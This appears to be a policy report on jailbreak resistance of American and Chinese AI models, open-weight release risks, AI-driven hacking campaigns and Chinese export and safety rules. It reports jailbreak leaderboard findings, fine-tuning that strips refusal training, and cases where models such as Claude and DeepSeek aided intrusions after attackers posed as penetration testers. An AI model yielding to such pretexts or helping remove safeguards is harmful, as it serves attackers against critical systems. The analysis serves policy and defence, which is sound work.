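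CAISI and Anthropic tested different models with different attacks, so GLM-5.3 may not be weaker than GLM-5.2. CAISI used jailbreaks that were already in circulation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) predicts that exact copies of public prompts will work less well, because developers patch the well-known ones, but that the ideas behind them will still work when reworded. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 against familiar prompts without making it much harder to jailbreak with new ones.

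### How much allied developers differ

Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading American models in July 2026. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. The attacks covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one area.

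The cost in the table is an estimate of what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak at random. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the lower limit for the two strongest models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
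| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the experts' attacks worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok fell to $24.

Claude and GPT may still be vulnerable despite the zeros. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which are often more powerful.

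Google and xAI are both allied developers with CAISI testing agreements. The leaderboard tests show that a developer can have a government testing agreement and still have weak safeguards, and that an attacker refused by Claude could have found a more compliant model without turning to a Chinese one. The tests took place before the two companies signed the White House accord, so they cannot show whether it has improved their safeguards.

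The leaderboard included no Chinese models, but FAR.AI's earlier test of DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a rough comparison. All three attacks in that test would have passed the 75 percent threshold in every area tested, which places DeepSeek's model closer to Grok and Gemini than to Claude and GPT. The comparison does not establish which of DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini is weakest, because the two tests used different attacks and requests.

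Ordinary safety benchmarks would not have revealed how much the American models differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. *A Safety Report*, whose contributors include researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59 percent on standard tests and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06 percent. FAR.AI tested later versions of both and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's.

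Safeguards seem to vary mainly with the effort developers put into them. In an earlier talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI reported that testers had broken every model they tried, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Breaking the safeguards on biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, probably because companies had put more work into biology.

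xAI's results follow the same pattern. The experts' attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four areas. A company can evidently fix one area and neglect the rest.

If effort matters more than capability, Chinese developers could improve their safeguards without better chips or larger models. But Davies also found that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and better training would probably close only part of that gap.

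The leaderboard suggests a fairly easy way to improve allied standards. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard only requires developers to withstand attacks that their competitors already defend against using publicly described methods. A rule based on it would have required Google and xAI to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, but catching up does not depend on a research breakthrough or on China's cooperation.

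### Testing for dangerous abilities and publishing the results

A company has to know what a model can do before it can decide which safeguards the model needs. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a safety framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

Z.ai published no such framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. It advertised the model's coding scores but, as CAISI noted, reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The SemiAnalysis review of Chinese releases suggests this is typical.

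Z.ai disclosed more when it launched GLM-5.3 two months later, in August. It published the model's scores on ExploitBench and on CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. It also gave selected security partners access for two weeks before it released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

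Z.ai's disclosure deserves only partial credit. Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A high hacking score therefore also served as advertising, and it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards work. Anthropic published its results on the safeguards about a month after the weights came out.

Some Chinese testing takes place outside the companies that build the best-known models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), apparently from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers dangers such as offensive hacking and self-replication, where a model copies itself to other machines, and proposes and tests ways to reduce them. Such work is evidence against the claim that Chinese researchers ignore catastrophic risk, but it does not commit DeepSeek or Moonshot to delay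 releasing a model that does badly on such tests.

A published framework does not guarantee that a model is secure. Google had a detailed one when FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for less than $300. FAR.AI also notes that companies have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with their previous one. That can show improvement without showing whether the new model is secure or how it compares with a competitor's.

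Open-weight developers can publish this kind of evidence too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied an open-weight model in November, assessed Beam's effect on the dangers of biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and offensive hacking, and concluded that it was limited in each case. In biology, the developer ran the same tests on 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. It ran each automated test three times and, for one test, reported refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a capable model that refuses most questions would look the same as one that doesn't know the answers, even though only the capable one could become dangerous once somebody removed its refusals.

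## How much do allied safeguards achieve when an open-weight substitute exists?

When Claude or GPT refuses a dangerous request, the user can give up, try to defeat the safeguard or switch to another model. If the user switches, the refusal prevents harm only to the extent that the other model is less helpful. Open-weight models are an obvious alternative because their developers have the least control over how people use them.

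### What publishing weights changes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep improving the safeguards after release. If someone finds a jailbreak, the company can patch the model, as The Next Web points out. It can also review a customer's requests together and close the account if it notices that questions which may each look innocent add up to an attack. The developer can't do any of this once someone is running a downloaded copy. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

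Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this while fine-tuning a model (training it further for their own purposes). Standard tests often miss the damage. A business that fine-tunes an open model on its own records could therefore end up with weaker safeguards than the developer supplied.

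Hardware costs limit who can run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks Chinese hackers, had recorded no attack using Kimi K3 and believed the model was too expensive for the hackers, who preferred DeepSeek's cheaper models (NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*).

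A safeguard that users can remove may still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove it. Commey assumes, for illustration, that the default safeguards on an open-weight model prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 percent less useful to defenders. The deterrent weakens once a skilled user removes the safeguards and publishes the altered model, because other people then only have to find that copy.

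### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers filter pre-training data to try to build a safeguard that users cannot easily remove. They delete documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns what is in them. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the weights and only teaches the model not to share it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred steps of further training can undo refusal training at negligible cost.

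Filtering a model's training data is a longer-lasting safeguard. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, and it withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But Maiwald and colleagues calculate that this much training takes only about ten hours on one advanced chip and costs around $50. An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable documents and knowing how to train a model on them than paying for the chip.

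Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, tested filtering the training data of protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and someone could misuse the models to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations and identify which parts of a protein touch when it folds.

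Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size and varied widely between virus families. Most of the loss in predicting mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed. Further training on the filtered-out proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

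Filtering therefore lets a developer remove a dangerous biology subject without damaging the rest of the model. It offers much less protection against someone who has the missing data and can train a model. Restoring the ability cost more for larger models in these tests, so it would probably cost more for a model as large as Kimi K3.

Cyber is harder to filter because programming and hacking use many of the same skills. A programmer who fixes a memory error has to understand how an attacker could exploit it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tests a related method, which marks hazardous documents instead of deleting them. In biology, general Wikipedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. For cyber, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the same field, because harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the model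 would otherwise refuse too much.

Chinese developers have started trying to limit their models' cyber abilities before release. Moonshot removed cyber data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by the company's own figures the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Tencent also reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in Business Standard. They quote Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, who considers the approach a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private, which is a surer safeguard.

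### How much harm moves to another model

Suppose the safeguards on allied models block 1,000 harmful attempts. In 300 cases the user gives up, and in the other 700 the user moves to an open model that is half as useful for the purpose. Those 700 attempts do as much harm as 350 would have done with an allied model, so the safeguards have still prevented 650 attempts' worth of harm.

More generally, let s be the share of blocked users who switch to the substitute, and let u be the substitute's usefulness as a fraction of the original's. The safeguards then prevent a share of the harm equal to 1 − s × u. The table shows this share for other values of s and u.

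| Share who switch | Usefulness of the substitute | Harm prevented, in attempts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 650 |
| 70% | 90% | 370 |
| 95% | 50% | 525 |
| 95% | 90% | 145 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Safeguards achieve little only when nearly everyone switches and the substitute is nearly as good. The most dangerous users are probably the most likely to switch and to get nearly as much from the substitute. Suppose safeguards block 1,000 attempts at misuse, and 700 of those users switch to a model half as useful. If every attempt carries equal potential harm, the safeguards prevent 650 attempts' worth of harm. If ten attempts account for half of the potential harm, and those ten users are among the 700 who switch, the figure falls to 576. If those ten are also skilled enough to get full value from the weaker model, it falls to 326.

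Average usefulness is a better guide to fraud and ordinary hacking, where there are many attempts, than to rare catastrophic attacks. This is because some attacks, such as biological ones, need a minimum level of help.

### What hackers used in 2025 and 2026

Switching models is already easy for hackers. ARTEX is an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. Its documentation suggests it can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

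In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike counted about 140 of the targets as compromised, some with only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after they got in at only nine of them.

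Most of the techniques were familiar, but the agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a human hacker. People still chose the targets and intervened at important points. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent login keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. The organisation had probably never changed the keys, and the agent used them to read officials' email. A group with stolen keys and experienced operators can do a lot with a model that is some way behind the best, so for such a group u may be close to 1.

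Attackers have reasons besides avoiding refusals to choose DeepSeek. An FBI alert of November 13 found that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' ARTEX systems it had analysed, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The bureau attributed this to the models' ability, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails" when users described their work as penetration testing (authorised attempts to find weaknesses) (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, 2026).

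UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents in one real intrusion had read roughly 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times as many as in UK AISI's test, which would cost about $1,190 with Opus and $17 with DeepSeek at the same rates. At those prices, a hacker might choose DeepSeek even if Claude never refused a request. The substitution formula would then overstate what allied safeguards achieve, because some of the harm would have been done with the cheaper model anyway.

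The group may not have needed open weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have saved money by running models on its own machines. If the group used DeepSeek's online service instead, DeepSeek could have seen its requests and closed its accounts.

The spread of ARTEX illustrates why a developer cannot recall something it has published. The program's author withdrew the code on October 8, after reports of abuse. CrowdStrike's hackers started using it nine days later, and other copies continue to circulate.

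Hackers have misused closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently after the hackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests. The FBI found hackers using much the same pretext on Chinese models.

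Smaller cases have followed. According to NDTV, TeamT5 found that a hacking group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A company that sells hacking software asked ChatGPT for help decrypting an employee's Signal messages. Attackers also steal customers' access to AI services. Amazon found one operation that used stolen accounts to pay for AI that searched for more accounts to steal.

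In the 2025 case, Anthropic could detect and disrupt the campaign because the requests passed through its systems. Developers can't do this when a group runs downloaded weights on its own servers, but disrupting a campaign doesn't prevent the group from continuing with another model. The number of victims in the two campaigns is not enough to determine which kind of model is riskier, because the campaigns took place about a year apart and used different tools, and investigators are less likely to discover misuse on a private server.

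### What defenders can finish in four or eight months

Safeguards on the leading model also delay misuse of a dangerous capability until a model without effective safeguards reaches it. Most estimates for mid-2026 put Chinese or open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading model. But the first sufficiently capable model without effective safeguards could be American. If users can easily jailbreak an allied competitor's equally capable model, the delay may be close to zero however far behind the Chinese developers are.

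The value of four extra months depends on what defenders are trying to do. Suppose the share of organisations that have yet to complete a protective measure shrinks by the same proportion each month. The share that have finished after L months is then 1 − e^(−L/m), where m is the average number of months the job takes.

| Average time to finish | Finished when L = 4 | Finished when L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
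| 1 month | 98% | Over 99% |
| 4 months | 63% | 86% |
| 12 months | 28% | 49% |
| 36 months | 11% | 20% |

A longer lead makes the most difference for jobs that take between a few months and a year. Four months is plenty for a software company to fix a known flaw in a program that updates itself. It may not be enough for a hospital that has to test every update on its medical equipment, and neither four nor eight months would let a utility replace machinery that its maker no longer supports. Defensive work in biology can take longer still. Even Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, developed exceptionally quickly, took almost eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to first authorisation.

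Defenders have far less time once sample code for an attack is public. CrowdStrike (2026) found that, among the attacks it observed between January and June on flaws with such code, 88 percent came within 48 hours of the code's release. Defenders therefore gain most from finding and repairing flaws before attackers learn about them.

Using the lead well can also create work, because every flaw an AI model finds needs a fix. Every published fix then gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. CrowdStrike's researchers think frontier models are probably adding to the number of disclosed flaws while the time available to repair them shrinks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. In July 2026 the White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-assisted discoveries and pass the important ones to the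 government and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the recipients repaired the flaws.

### Which side waits longer for a substitute

The lead-time calculation assumes that defenders can use the leading model while attackers cannot. But restrictions can also block defenders. Hugging Face found this in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its records of the attack because the records contained real attack commands.

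Commey's paper uses a mathematical model to examine when developers should publish weights. It compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. It distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as government hackers, from opportunistic ones, who have few other ways to get a capable model.

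If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute. They might steal one, distill one, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate λ, so the chance that it has one after t years is:

a = 1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The average wait is the inverse of the rate, or about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, an adversary has a 61 percent chance of having a substitute, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Withholding the model delays both groups, but it delays defenders more.

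To compare the groups over time, Commey adds up the period during which each can expect to have a substitute, giving less weight to later years. If ρ is the discount rate, the total is:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, A is about 2.09 for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. A always rises with λ, so restriction favors whichever group finds substitutes faster.

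Publishing the weights immediately gives the model to everyone who can run it. How much this adds after a year depends on who would still have lacked a substitute. If the model is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, publication adds e^(−λ) of its full value, or about 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. Commey's baseline assumes the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, which brings the figures closer together, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

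The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability but only 0.22 to the defenders'.

Even when defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, publishing a model can do more harm than good, because it gives almost the full value of the model to opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have found no substitute. If a unit of capability did as much harm in each attacking group's hands as good in the defenders' hands, publication would add 0.50 units of benefit and 1.39 units of harm. Commey separately includes a one-time, irreversible loss that may occur if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

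In the baseline, early access for defenders followed by publication is best, and immediate publication with safeguards is a close second. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was best in 18 percent of them, but that share ranged from 2.5 percent in the quarter of the range with the least assumed opportunistic misuse to 38 percent in the quarter with the most. He warns that these shares are not probabilities, and the rates are illustrations, not estimates from data.

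His formula for early access gives another way to compare leads of four and eight months. Suppose selected defenders put protection in place at the baseline rate of 2.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. The chance that a defender finishes before both publication and an adversary's finding a substitute is 50 percent with a four-month lead and 65 percent with an eight-month lead. Even an unlimited lead would raise it only to 72 percent, because the adversary might find a substitute first.

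In Commey's model, each group finds substitutes independently. This poorly describes a Chinese open-weight release, which reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. How long each group waits then depends on whether it can use the model. A hacker has little reason to care where a model comes from, while a defence contractor may have rules against Chinese software. The defender could therefore wait longer for a usable substitute, even though the weights are free to download.

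Commey also considers an adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Restricting another model takes nothing away from that adversary but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The hackers in the 2026 campaign seem to have had such a substitute for attacks on ordinary corporate and government networks. But a model adequate for these attacks may not be adequate for the hardest ones.

### Marginal risk

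Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, which Commey summarises as its danger compared with that of the substitutes people already have. If a search engine or an older model gives the same help, a new release adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues also argued that being able to customise open models, and the difficulty of monitoring them, bring both benefits and harms.

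Comparing a new open model with what was already available is the right way to judge a single release, and it avoids blaming the model for help attackers could already get. Applied repeatedly, though, this comparison can miss a gradual increase. If each new open model gave attackers 5 percent more help than the best one before it, every release would look fairly harmless, but the help available would double after 15 releases.

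In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this was not evidence of safety. Models improve quickly, and people may not discover that one has crossed a dangerous threshold until its weights are public. This argument is reasonable, but on its own it would justify blocking almost any release, since nobody can prove that a model won't be misused. Before publishing weights, developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing what an attacker could do with them.

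In August 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on 264 hacking challenges to make them as dangerous as it could, then measured the result, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In simulated network attacks, every model in the comparison scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated attack. A developer's finding that an open model adds little risk can therefore be sound at the time but of little use for predicting the risk from the next release.

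Safeguards on one model prevent only the harm that users couldn't cause with another. By November 2026, refusing to help with common network attacks probably achieved less than a year earlier, because DeepSeek offered a cheap alternative. The case was different for the hardest attacks, such as taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine. Leading American models sometimes managed this in the July tests, but Kimi K3 never did. As long as no open model can do this, safeguards on the leading models prevent most of the harm they appear to prevent. The first developer to release the weights of a model that can do it would add far more risk than those that follow.

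## What safety rules do Chinese developers already face?

Chinese developers have no testing agreement with CAISI or UK AISI, but Chinese regulators require companies to assess and register a chatbot before offering it to the public in China. No US federal law requires this of American companies. How much the Chinese rules reduce catastrophic risk depends on which dangers they cover and whether they apply to model weights that people download abroad.

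### Registration and content rules

The main law is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures forbid output that threatens state power, national unity or "core socialist values", along with terrorist propaganda, discrimination, pornography and false information.

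In early 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document on how to do the assessment, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values (a heading that includes violence and terrorism), nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy, and two concern unreliable answers in specialised fields. The list does not mention the risk of a model helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

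The document's general provisions do cover those dangers. They tell companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the document sets no test or pass mark for them.

The tests it does contain suit political content better than catastrophic misuse. A company must assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse 95 percent of a sample of them. It also can't refuse more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable questions, some about Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. Occasional failures are tolerable in censorship, but somebody planning an attack may need only one good answer. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of refusing each of 20 reworded requests, it would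 have a 64 percent chance of answering at least one.

The 2023 measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it there, and a foreign hacker who runs downloaded weights is not using a registered service. DeepSeek and Alibaba offer services in China, so they have to register them. But the assessment tests a service's answers to questions, not how far the model could get into a company's network or what it would do after a user had removed its refusals.

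Registration still has some value for catastrophic risk. It has made companies build filters and hire people to test models, and it gives the regulator a way to stop a launch. If Beijing decided to require tests for hacking or biological abilities, it could add them to a process companies already follow. There are some signs that it is moving in that direction. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, though in general terms. Ding and Anderson reported that in early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, said the country intended to build security measures into the development process, and that the commission said it was speeding up new safety standards.

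### Promises and guidance

Some Chinese companies have made promises about catastrophic risk, and one did so alongside allied developers. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company agreed to publish a framework defining what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Z.ai has therefore not been entirely outside the allied arrangements, but two years later it released GLM-5.2 without publishing a framework for it, and the commitments include no penalty for that.

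In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the government-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about safety and study the risks of frontier systems. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company would have to stop. The promise to look for weaknesses seems to have had little effect on DeepSeek, since an old public jailbreak still worked unchanged on its V4 Pro model in 2026.

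Official guidance now covers more dangers than the 31 risks in the 2024 document. TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It discusses loss of human control, the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and how a flaw in an open model can spread to everything people build on it. The framework is not law, but TC260 also writes the standards regulators use, so it is a reasonable guide to what regulators may require later.

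The most specific Chinese document on dangerous capabilities is the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed further or deployed until the risk falls. The framework resembles those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is advice to other developers rather than a company's promise about its own models.

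China also has a counterpart to UK AISI, at least in name. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main job as representing China in international discussions, along with advising the government. Its greatest asset may be the connections of its leading figures, who include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

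As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not test models and could not impose requirements on developers. Three of its members did run tests, which Singer and colleagues found checked for risks ranging from damage to China's image to advice on dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. CnAISDA thus gives foreign institutes an organization to talk to, but it could not have examined Kimi K3 before its release and told Moonshot to delay it, just as CAISI cannot order an American company to delay a release.

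### What Announcement 48 proposes

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed the first Chinese controls aimed at what AI systems can do rather than the content they produce. Their Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports. Like the 2025 edition, MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

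Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the entries. One ban covers AI that generates malicious code and hides it from security software, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers high-performance AI agents for use in such systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, since defenders use it too. Certain agents and chip designs would also need a licence, as would the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

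The proposal would also ban the export of specified techniques for giving pathogens new abilities. This entry is in the biomedicine list and does not involve AI. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exceptions for other biomedical technology don't apply to it.

For open-weight models, the most important entry is the licence for "world-leading" ones. It covers a model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, examined the three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

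- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model, the same figure as in a Californian law. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by October 20. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 qualify: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or something similar. The draft does not name a ranking body.

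None of these thresholds measures danger directly. The second would not cover DeepSeek's models, which hackers used most in 2026, because none of them had 2 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid that threshold by building a slightly smaller model, though perhaps not for long. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third threshold would probably cover DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came second on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, but it could equally cover a model for being one of the ten safest in the world.

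### When a downloadable model counts as an export

The ministry counts a transfer as an export if it moves a restricted technology from inside China to outside, so a company can export a model without sending anything through customs. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's answers on whether the main ways of supplying a model count as exports. The table applies those answers to a model that would need a licence.

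| How the developer supplies the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Export, but with an automatic licence |
| Published the weights earlier | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model on servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
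| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model |

With an automatic licence, the company reports the export and can go ahead almost at once. The draft is therefore much less strict about open-weight release than about a private installation for a foreign customer. Yet open-weight release carries the greater risk of catastrophic misuse, because nobody controls the use of published weights, while a bank that installs a Chinese model on its own servers can control who uses it.

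The control exempts technology that is already public, so it can only work when technology is first released. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

The ban on malicious-code technology could be much stricter, because the automatic licences cover restricted technologies but not banned ones. Its effect depends largely on whether it covers general-purpose models that can write good malware. If it does, a developer might have to weaken its next model or keep the weights in China. If the ban covers only specialised attack tools, it would do little about models like DeepSeek's, which hackers connect to their own tools. As of November 20, Akin considered the scope of the controls unsettled.

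Even a broad export ban would not stop people in China from using the technology, and the group behind the largest known ARTEX campaign had links to China.

### What is in force and what is still a draft

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the 40 listed technologies, and this will continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty extends to exports that were already under way. Beijing News' *两部门就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces the announcement's list of actions that require registration:

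- transferring ownership of a technology abroad
- licensing a technology in China for use abroad
- passing ownership or control of a technology in China to a foreign entity
- anything else the ministry specifies later

The list does not name open-weight release, but such a release probably falls under licensing, since developers publish weights under a licence that people abroad can use. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

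About a week after the announcement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state-media account did not name the model versions or the destination countries.

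Registration gives the ministry advance notice of releases and a record of who is exporting what, but it is not a safety review. The main items a company must supply are its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. They do not include safety test results. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the catalogue and believes that Beijing wants the data to help it decide what to license.

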